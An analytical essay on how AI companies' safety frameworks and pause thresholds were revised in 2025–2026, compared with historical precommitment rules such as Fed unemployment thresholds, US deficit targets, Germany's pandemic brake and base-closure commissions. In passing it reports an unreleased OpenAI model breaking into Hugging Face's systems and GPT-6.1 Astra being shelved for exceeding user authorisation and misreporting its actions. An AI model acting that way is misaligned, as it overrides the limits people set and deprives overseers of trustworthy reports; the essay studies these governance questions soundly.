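In version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely at the threshold for automated AI research. There, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even a state-backed team couldn't use or steal its model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for stopping theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep full records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish what it finds. It wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

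Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. But Williams and Freund point out that it changed its default for future protections. It used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors didn't match them, and it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

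A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic grades in public but doesn't treat as hard commitments. One was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find them. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed it, unlike much of the wording in company frameworks, but Anthropic assessed the result itself.

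Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report that covers its public models and its most worrying internal ones. It must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that risk. If a large part of its case is that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic could therefore publicly call a risk high and still go ahead. Williams and Freund think such a report would attract much less attention than a pause, which could have shown other companies and governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously.

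The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers of the public version can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers see almost everything and publish their opinion, but they can't block a release. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers.

A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so the wording of that threshold helps determine when outsiders can examine the model. Anthropic has changed the wording twice since February. Version 3.0 described a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. If computation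 and better methods normally multiply effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the pace means multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

In the July version, the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over an extended period without much help from AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold would not be crossed if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes, because steady progress gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration. This makes sense if the worry is speed, but it is less reassuring to someone who worries that people will stop understanding research done mostly by AI. The policy partly covers that case with a second test, which a model meets if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

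### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Ambiguous test results had weakened its case that others should act. The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments had acted slowly. And a company acting alone couldn't meet the requirements at higher levels. For example, RAND had found that meeting its strictest security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would violate the spirit of the policy.

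None of these reasons is that the danger had shrunk. The second is particularly awkward for supporters of thresholds, because Anthropic had hoped that crossing them would prompt governments to act, and it later cited governments' inaction as a reason to drop the commitment.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to invent these policies and joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the work on version 3.0. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the old thresholds had created bad incentives. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect those models against state-backed attackers in that time unless Anthropic paused, perhaps for years, or restricted their use almost as severely. He didn't think Anthropic should do either alone. The people assessing a model therefore knew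 that an unwelcome finding could stop the company, which gave them a reason not to reach it. That pressure can distort their judgment without anyone lying, because when the evidence is ambiguous, they can choose which doubts to investigate further.

Karnofsky thinks thresholds work best when they set ambitious but achievable targets. His example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which needed cooperation from departments with different managers and priorities. He believes the company wouldn't have achieved it without something much like the RSP, though he isn't sure it was worth the effort.

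This account of Anthropic's position is persuasive, and it damages the case for pause triggers that companies apply to themselves. A company has a strong reason to find its model safe when crossing a threshold would force it to stop. Requiring only what the company can manage leaves it little reason to cheat, but such a threshold will probably never stop it. Anthropic could in principle have kept the requirement to pause and let somebody else judge whether its models were safe. However, it noted that no well-established organisations yet existed even to review its reports. The new policy also keeps a milder version of the bad incentive, since Anthropic can still avoid a compulsory outside review by concluding that a model isn't highly capable.

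### Was it a promise?

Critics accuse Anthropic of having presented the RSP as binding. Oliver Habryka recalls that its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. When he asked about what he saw as a broken promise not to push AI capabilities forward, they told him that any such promise had been vague, but that the RSP was explicit and he should hold Anthropic to it. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions based on the commitment to pause.

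Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that he had expected a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically. He guessed the complaints had some truth to them, but had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He also accepted that it had been easy to think Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause, and wrote that the company was responsible for that impression.

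Anthropic promised to pause, but with an exception in a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy broadened it to cover any developer that was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. A careful reader in 2023 could therefore expect Anthropic to pause in almost any ordinary situation, but had much less reason to expect this by late 2024.

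Anthropic didn't use the exception, though. Its current policy describes the feared situation, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, and states that it "has not yet arisen". Invoking the exception would have committed Anthropic to a serious effort to persuade the US government to act, whereas amending the policy required only the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust.

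The critics are therefore right that Anthropic withdrew a promise, although it had never ruled out doing so. But its right to amend the policy is a poor defence if the policy was meant to bind the company. A binding policy needs someone who will refuse when the company's leaders ask to be released from it, and Anthropic's board agreed when they asked.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. They thought Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the exception, or dropped the promise and explained why. They preferred the last because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. That is a fair defence of the decision, but it also implies that the 2023 policy was always unlikely to produce the slowdown some people had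 counted on.

Anthropic can still stop if it chooses, as Version 3.1 made explicit. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he didn't name a test result that would change his mind.

### Revisions at other companies

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four risk levels. In April 2025, OpenAI kept only High and Critical. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that the lower levels had helped people think about how far a model had come, even though they triggered little. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability under the framework. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal safety group advises on these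 safeguards, but the company's leaders may reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. This began to matter in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release, and paused work on it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. On 18 August, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it did so because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that OpenAI had mostly written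 in 2023.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model soon afterwards.

This is some of the best evidence that a threshold written years in advance can slow a company down. OpenAI stopped some work when it only suspected that the threshold had been crossed. But the halt lasted only weeks, and OpenAI was working out the safeguards and rewriting the framework while a valuable product was on hold. Anthropic had faced a similar problem with ASL-4. A company that doesn't decide in advance how to respond to a distant threshold will have to decide when it has the most to lose from a strict response.

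Google DeepMind mostly added to its framework. In September 2025, it introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Meta's framework, published in February 2025, can become looser without being rewritten. It reserves its critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a Meta model could drop below that level if a rival released a model that enabled the same outcome.

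xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a finished version within three months, but took about six. The finished version has unusually exact pass marks. On one honesty test, for example, xAI requires a model to lie in fewer than half of the cases. Anyone with access to the model can check this, but a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass.

Even before Anthropic dropped its promise, company commitments to stop work were weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. On commitments to halt development, four companies scored 50 percent and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. These scores measure what companies wrote, and their conduct can be better or worse. OpenAI's halt in August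 2026 shows that a company with an incomplete written commitment may still stop for a while.

### Five ways to loosen a threshold

A company can avoid a threshold's requirements without openly breaking its policy. The documented cases show where companies have opportunities to do this, but they don't prove that anyone meant to.

The most direct way to change a threshold is to redefine it. Until February 2026, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic would have crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. The company would then have had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue the wrong goals. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two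 weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy abolished the threshold and kept only the higher one, for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it was voluntarily doing some of what the old threshold would have required.

A company can leave a capability level unchanged but narrow the safeguards required at that level, as in the ASL-3 footnote. In another case, in 2024, Anthropic removed protection against distillation (training a copycat model on the original's answers) from its ASL-2 security standard. It reasoned that models at that level hadn't yet reached dangerous thresholds.

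The choice of test can matter as much as the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. A model that succeeds on 20 percent of single attempts has about an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. Whether a model appears dangerous can therefore depend on how many attempts the test allows. Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to show the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale between the tested model and the threshold. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, and dropped the fixed margin from its new policy because nobody could measure it confidently.

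Delay is harder to judge, because careful testing takes time. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy allowed six months. The company argued that the short deadline had led to rushed work, which is plausible, but a longer interval also gives a model more time to improve between checks. Other companies have released models before their safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July, a month before it finished its safety framework.

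Finally, a rule may cover products but not the models a company uses or tests internally. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Constantin, Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. The lapse seems to have been a mistake rather than an evasion, but a rule that applied only at release would have missed the danger in either case. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for all models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model, which takes about 20 percent more computation. Anthropic also included internal models in its Risk Reports.

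Companies could guard against most of these problems by applying a looser rule only to models whose training begins after the change. Anthropic would then have had to protect Opus 4 under the earlier ASL-3 footnote. But a company would sometimes have to follow a bad rule for months, and evaluations go out of date quickly.

### The model OpenAI shelved

Companies also hold models back when no published threshold seems to require it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The company said the model fell just short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI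 Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). These tested whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and how it reported its actions, and failures in both make a model difficult to supervise.

OpenAI probably hadn't published this bar beforehand. Its framework set thresholds for dangerous abilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day the news broke, offered some initial guidelines for showing that a training run is safe and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. If the bar was the previous model's score, it was clear and easy to apply, but it required only that each new model be no worse than the last.

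OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that companies sometimes give up a release for safety. It is much weaker evidence for pre-committed thresholds, since OpenAI seems to have relied on its own judgment and could have released the model without breaking a public promise. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the choice but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

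Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model, announced in November, also depended on judgment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to develop stronger protections, including against unauthorised hacking. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a short delay may hurt a company's standing with investors less than its leaders fear. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", so Anthropic decides both what it must achieve and whether it has achieved it.

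## How pre-set triggers fared in other political disputes

Politicians and officials have often bound themselves to a rule in advance so that a painful step would look less like somebody's choice. Some rules were easier to escape than others once the step came close. The US Federal Reserve could drop its unemployment threshold by a committee vote, while Congress needed a new law to escape its deficit targets. Germany wrote its pandemic "emergency brake" into a law that lasted ten weeks. Congress left the choice of which military bases to close to an independent commission instead of a numerical trigger.

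### The Federal Reserve's unemployment threshold

Like Anthropic with its RSP, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wrote its own rule, applied it and could rewrite it. In December 2012, the Federal Reserve (2012) announced that it expected to keep its main interest rate between 0 and 0.25 percent at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent. Forecast inflation also had to stay at or below 2.5 percent, and the public's longer-term expectations of inflation had to remain steady. Eleven of the 12 voting members agreed. Appelbaum (2012) reported in *Fed ties rates to joblessness; 6.5% is target* that the bank had never before published such a specific economic objective.

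This was a promise to delay raising interest rates, a painful step, and it didn't commit the Fed to raising them later. In the *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* from March 2013, Ben Bernanke called the figures "thresholds, not triggers", meaning that crossing one would not automatically raise rates. Markets reacted badly that June when he linked the winding down of the Fed's bond purchases to 7 percent unemployment, and by September he was declining to name another figure, according to PBS NewsHour's *Bernanke vague on unemployment threshold for tapering* (2013).

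The Labor Department publishes the unemployment rate every month, so nobody could accuse the Fed of inventing the number, but it was hard to interpret. The official rate counts people without jobs as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it falls both when people find jobs and when they stop looking. It fell faster than the Fed had expected, while inflation stayed lower than expected. In December 2013, the Fed said it would probably keep interest rates near zero well after unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. Three months later, it dropped the threshold. CNNMoney (2014) reported that unemployment stood at 6.7 percent at the time and that the Fed thought it could reach 6.1 percent within the year.

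Janet Yellen, Bernanke's successor, denied that the threshold had failed. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014), she said that people now wanted to know what the Fed would do once unemployment fell below 6.5 percent, and that it had never considered one indicator enough to judge the labour market. She added that the original promise had been easy to make, since at higher unemployment the committee "wouldn't dream of" raising rates unless inflation became a serious concern. Distant thresholds can similarly attract wide agreement because they rule out only actions that nobody yet wants to take.

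Three-quarters of the economists in a Bloomberg survey had expected the change, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fed changes interest rate policy linking to wider data range* (2014). Narayana Kocherlakota, the only committee member to dissent, argued in the Minneapolis Fed's *Statement on Dissenting Vote at March 19, 2014, Meeting* (2014) that the new wording made the Fed's commitment to 2 percent inflation less credible and its policy less certain.

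The Fed kept its literal promise. It didn't raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5 percent. But publishing a threshold didn't keep its decisions out of politics. In the summer of 2014, House Republicans introduced a bill that would have required the Fed to adopt a rule for setting rates and explain any departure from it. Yellen opposed the bill.

### The deficit targets of 1985

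Congress made its own rule harder to change by putting it into law. The federal deficit reached $212 billion in 1985, or 5.1 percent of the economy, and the Democratic House, the Republican Senate and President Reagan disagreed about how to reduce it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), they settled on the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, named after two Republican senators and a Democrat. The Act set a maximum deficit for each year, falling from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991, but did not specify which taxes to raise or which programmes to cut.

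If the forecast deficit was too high, the president had to order automatic spending cuts, known as a sequester. Half would come from defence and half from other programmes, so both parties had something to protect. Phil Gramm later said that the threat of the cuts was meant to "force compromise and action", and that the aim was never to use them. Reason's *Revive Gramm-Rudmann* recalls that Gramm's co-sponsor, Warren Rudman, called the measure "a bad idea whose time has come".

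At first, the White House and Congress each supplied a forecast, and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, reviewed both and decided how much the president had to cut. In July 1986, the Supreme Court ruled that an officer of the legislative branch could not compel the president to act. In 1987, Congress passed a law that gave the job to the president's own budget director. The law also raised the deficit target for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion and the target for 1990 from $36 billion to $100 billion, and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993.

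The government also found ways to meet the targets on paper. Officials judged compliance from a forecast they made each August, so the government could sell assets or move payments into another year without changing the long-term deficit.

*Budget Sequesters* (Keith, 2004) lists what happened when deficit targets triggered cuts. An $11.7 billion cut in 1986, the most the law allowed that year, took effect in full. A budget deal replaced a $20 billion cut for 1988 after two months, and Congress reduced a $16.1 billion cut for 1990 to about $4.6 billion. In those three years, the actual deficit exceeded the target by an average of about $60 billion.

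The threatened cuts became much larger in the autumn of 1990. The deficit target for 1991 was $64 billion, but the budget office forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion. Closing the gap would have meant cutting $41.7 billion each from defence and other programmes, or 34.7 percent of the defence spending open to cuts and 31.6 percent of the other spending open to cuts. These percentages were so high partly because the law exempted Social Security, Medicaid and many other programmes. They imply that only about $250 billion of spending was open to cuts. The same saving would have been about 7 percent of all government spending apart from interest, which was roughly $1.1 trillion.

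Reischauer (1992), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, told a House committee that the threatened cuts had become too large for anyone to believe they would happen. The exemptions also gave supporters of protected programmes a reason to block any deal, since a deal might cut those programmes and the automatic cuts could not.

President George H. W. Bush and leaders of both parties agreed on a five-year plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion. The trigger helped force the compromise its designers had wanted, but it didn't protect the people who made the deal from political backlash. Bush had promised not to raise taxes, most House Republicans voted against the final plan, and opponents attacked him over the broken promise until he left office.

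Mitchell (1990) defended even this trigger in *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, noting that federal spending had grown by 1.4 percent a year after inflation since the law passed, compared with 4 percent a year in the first half of the 1980s. That suggests some restraint, although Reagan's military build-up was also ending. By then, Ernest Hollings, the Democrat among the law's three authors, had disowned the law.

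The law that accompanied the 1990 deal limited the spending that Congress approves each year and required Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts or benefits. Reischauer preferred this approach because it penalized legislators for their own decisions, whereas a fixed deficit target could also penalize them for a recession. The law lasted until 2002 and never triggered another large automatic cut, though Congress passed special laws to avoid some in its final years. Anderson (2002), in *Budgetary Discipline*, attributed the law's decline to success, because once unexpected surpluses arrived in the late 1990s, the parties no longer shared the goal of reducing the deficit and stopped obeying rules that had hardly changed.

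### Germany's emergency brake

Germany tried a voluntary trigger before it passed a law. In March 2021, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the 16 states agreed to restore restrictions wherever weekly coronavirus infections passed 100 per 100,000 people. Several states softened or delayed the restrictions when their infections passed that level. *Germany's top court upholds night curfews in COVID-19 fight* (Fiji Times) reports that Merkel drew up stricter federal rules after some states refused to impose tough measures.

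The new law took effect on 23 April. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021) sets out its terms, which were more complete than those of any AI company's policy. If the rate in a city or district was above 100 for three days in a row, restrictions began two days later. A household could meet only one other person, and most people had to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Schools had to close above 165, according to DW. The restrictions ended two days after the rate had stayed below 100 for five working days in a row, and the law's scheme expired on 30 June.

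The restrictions applied without any decision by a local politician, but the Bundestag had passed the law creating them by only 342 votes to 250, with 64 abstentions. Merkel's Christian Democrats and their Social Democratic partners supported it, the Greens abstained, and the other opposition parties voted against it.

Critics objected to the indicator as well as the restrictions. Recorded infections depend on how many people get tested. If two districts each have 300 infections per 100,000 people, but one detects half of them and the other a quarter, they will report rates of 150 and 75, and only the district that tests more will face restrictions. Critics also argued that the same infection rate meant less danger once the oldest people had been vaccinated, and many preferred to count hospital or intensive-care patients. The infection rate had one clear advantage, though, because it rose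 well before hospitals filled.

By mid-August, people had filed more than 300 lawsuits and constitutional complaints, IamExpat reports. The civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte filed one on behalf of 12 people, including politicians from the Greens, the Free Democrats, the Left and a party in the governing coalition, the Social Democrats.

The court refused to suspend the curfew in May and upheld the law in November. It found that the legislature had relied on sound evidence, including data from the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, and had acted within its discretion in choosing both the indicator and the number 100. The ruling settled who was entitled to choose the threshold, but it didn't show that 100 was better than 80 or 150, and probably no court could have.

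Infections fell soon after the law took effect, though vaccination and warmer weather probably helped too. On 5 May, the national rate was 132 infections per 100,000 people, the lowest in three weeks. The law's restrictions were available for about two months, and no district was under them the whole time. In September, the Bundestag made hospital admissions the main indicator for later measures. By the end of November, some regions had passed 1,000 infections per 100,000, and politicians were still avoiding another nationwide lockdown, according to Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Final decisions on the federal emergency brake*.

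Vaccines were a good reason not to apply the old threshold to that wave. But the emergency brake lasted its full term partly because the term was so short. It expired before the public lost patience, so nobody learned whether the parties would have kept it through a second winter.

### The base-closure commissions

By the late 1980s, most members of Congress accepted that the United States had too many military bases, but each defended the ones at home. The political scientist Kenneth Mayer, writing in a magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of a dairy farm that supplied the Naval Academy. The navy tried to close it in 1965, but Congress passed a law forbidding the closure and didn't repeal it until 1998.

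Legislators also distrusted the Pentagon's reasons for choosing which bases to close. *Another BRAC Now* (Smith and Preble 2018) describes how presidents and the Pentagon sometimes threatened closures to pressure members of Congress. When Congress asked for savings in 1986, the defense secretary offered three bases, all in the districts of prominent Democrats. When a later secretary, Dick Cheney, proposed a longer list in 1990, Democrats complained that 98 percent of the lost jobs would be in their districts.

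Congress first used an independent commission to close military bases in 1988, and set up a more elaborate process in 1990. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* describes the 1990 process. The Pentagon proposed a list of bases using published criteria, and Congress's audit office checked its analysis. A commission that the president appointed after consulting leaders of both parties could then add or remove bases. After that, neither the president nor Congress could remove individual bases. The president could accept the commission's list or send it back once for revision. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the entire list within 45 days.

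These rules made it hard to protect an individual base but still let members protest. The House voted 364 to 60 against overturning the 1991 list and 345 to 75 against overturning the 1995 list. Frank Tejeda, a Texas Democrat whose district was about to lose jobs, told colleagues that his speech probably came "under the rubric of a primal scream". The first four commissions recommended closing 98 major bases. *Base Instincts* (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2025) estimates that all the rounds together now save $13.8 billion a year.

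Mayer explained this success much as Buchanan and Tullock explained agreement on general rules. Members could support closures in principle before they knew whose bases would close, and could blame the commission afterwards. He thought this worked best when people agreed on the goal and disagreed only about who should bear the losses. He also worried that the commissions were largely unaccountable, and said their good results did not make them a general model for difficult decisions.

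The process was also less neutral in practice than it was designed to be. In 1995, President Clinton accepted a closure list that included two large air force depots in California and Texas, but planned to keep most of the jobs there by giving the work to private contractors. Many in Congress saw this as political interference and refused to authorise the next two rounds the Pentagon requested. Congress allowed one more round, in 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, that round's initial costs rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion, and by 2019 Congress was regularly adding bans on new rounds to defence bills.

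The resistance wasn't simply partisan. Gould (2017) reported in *Inhofe* that when the Trump administration asked for a new round in 2017, a leading Republican opposed it and a leading Democrat supported it. The commissions could bind Congress once a round began, but Congress still had to agree to begin one.

### Why some rules held

Four cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature, but they do rule out some simple explanations.

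| Rule | Who produced the finding | How to escape it | Who would bear the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve threshold | Labor Department | Committee vote | Borrowers, if rates rose | Dropped before unemployment reached it |
| Deficit targets | President's budget office, after 1987 | New law | Most unprotected programmes | Loosened, then replaced |
| Emergency brake | Federal health agency | New law, or wait until 30 June | People in districts above 100 | Lasted until it expired |
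| Base closures | Independent commission | Law rejecting the whole list | Communities that lost a base | All five lists took effect, but new rounds stopped |

Outside assessors helped only when they also controlled the response. The Labor Department produced the unemployment figures, but the Fed could decide that they no longer mattered. The base commissions decided which bases would close, and the Pentagon then had to close them. An independent laboratory that tests AI models would be more like the Labor Department than a base commission if AI companies could ignore or reinterpret its results.

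Whether a rule survives also depends partly on how many legislators it hurts, not only on how hard it is to change legally. The deficit cuts and the base closures would both go ahead unless Congress passed a law to stop them. The cuts threatened something that almost every member cared about, so it was easy to find a majority for changing the rule. But each list of base closures hurt only a minority of members, from both parties, and the rest had reason to leave it alone.

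Reischauer's advice to spread the pain widely was about a threat meant to push people into a deal. People who want a slowdown in AI usually want the triggered response to happen, so a trigger that stops one company at a time might be politically safer than one that stops the whole industry, because the other companies would have less reason to join a campaign for repeal. A serious drawback is that the company that had to stop could say the rule targeted it, and its rivals might soon build the same capability.

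The size of the required response also mattered. Congress carried out the 1986 cut, which the law had capped, but not the cuts of about a third that it faced in 1990. German districts faced weeks of restrictions, and the Pentagon had six years to close a base. Anthropic's old RSP was more like the 1990 case, since Karnofsky thought its next requirements might have forced the company to pause for years.

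### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments already had routine measurements for three of these rules, and the harms were familiar. Officials had published unemployment and deficit figures for decades. Germany had counted coronavirus infections for a year and lost more than 80,000 people before the emergency brake took effect. People argued about what the numbers meant, but they already knew that recessions and full hospitals were possible. AI companies and their critics still disagree about how to measure automated research, and many doubt that the harm will ever come. The Fed couldn't keep to a threshold based on the well-established unemployment rate, and an AI regulator will probably find it harder to keep to one based on a new measure.

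The base commissions needed no such number, so they are the most tempting model for AI. They only had to choose which bases to close, because Congress had already agreed that some should. An AI commission might have to decide whether anyone should stop at all, and Mayer's explanation gives little reason to expect people who disagree about that to accept its decision.

The earlier rules also left room for mistakes. Congress could miss a deficit target by $60 billion and try again the next year, and it improved the base-closure process after the first round. AI could do irreversible harm, which is a good reason to make a trigger stricter but also means that legislators may have to get the rule right without that kind of practice.

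## Whether a trigger can hold when rivals do not share it

Congress's deficit targets and Germany's emergency brake applied to everyone under one government. An AI company that obeys a trigger competes with others that never adopted it, and a government that stops its own companies can't stop those abroad. Critics of triggers object that whoever obeys will fall behind competitors and leave the world no safer, because somebody less careful will build the dangerous model anyway.

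Anthropic made the corporate version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the national version, the careless rival is China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks Amodei has not shown why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous, but still agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

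The strength of the objection depends on the danger. If two companies' models can both give weapons advice and only one company stops, a terrorist can use the other's model, so the pause achieves little. But a lone pause can reduce the risk of accidents. If each company independently runs a 5 percent risk of losing control of a model and causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.75 percent, and it falls to 5 percent when one of them stops. Anthropic claimed only that a lone pause could make the world less safe. In this example, that would happen only if the pause raised the other company's risk from 5 percent to more than 9.75 percent, perhaps by giving it the money and customers to build faster.

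### Escape clauses

An escape clause is meant to answer the objection by releasing a company from its promise when rivals don't do the same. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky suggested that a company might reserve the right to drop its commitments if someone not bound by them is "close to building more capable models than ours".

METR's suggested wording, which Karnofsky reproduces in a note, is harder to use. Before continuing, the company would need strong reason to think that others were pressing ahead with comparably dangerous models, and it would have to exhaust other ways of reducing the risk. While continuing, it would have to work with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself. It would also have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work was "no longer safe".

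The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer, but this requires little if the other developer has almost no protections.

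In version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, an appendix now lists the situations in which the company would delay a "highly capable" model, rather than exceptions to a promise to pause. A highly capable model is roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead disappears. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

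The condition requires all such competitors to meet the standard. If Anthropic had five, each with an independent 80 percent chance of meeting it, all five would do so only about 33 percent of the time. Under the appendix, Anthropic promises no delay when rivals are close behind and one of them is careless, which is the situation people who worry about a race most expect.

Supporters can reply that an escape clause makes a promise more honest, because a company that would break an unconditional promise under pressure does better to say in advance what would make it do so. This argument is good if the condition is unusual and outsiders can tell whether it holds. In 2024, Karnofsky could reasonably hope that nobody would need his clause soon, because the few developers likely to build the next generation of models had shown interest in if-then commitments. By August 2026, China's Kimi K3 had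 matched frontier models, and none of the twelve frameworks that Bengio and colleagues listed came from a company in mainland China. A company that adopted Karnofsky's wording now could probably abandon its commitment whenever it liked.

METR's wording is better because it would make leaving the commitment embarrassing. But Anthropic's old policy also had an exception that came with duties to governments, and the company amended the policy without using that exception. A demanding escape clause only binds a company if rewriting the policy is no easier than using the clause.

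### Two parties and a chance of getting caught

A small example shows when a promise to slow together might hold. A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, then to B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If nobody can check, A does better by racing whatever B does: A gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B has the same incentives. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer to slow together and get 3 each.

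Let q be the chance that one party detects the other's cheating, and suppose detection sends both back to racing. A party that cheats expects q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4, or 4 − 3q. An honest party gets 3, so cheating gains it nothing if q is at least one third. On these numbers, a mutual trigger can hold even with fairly poor inspection.

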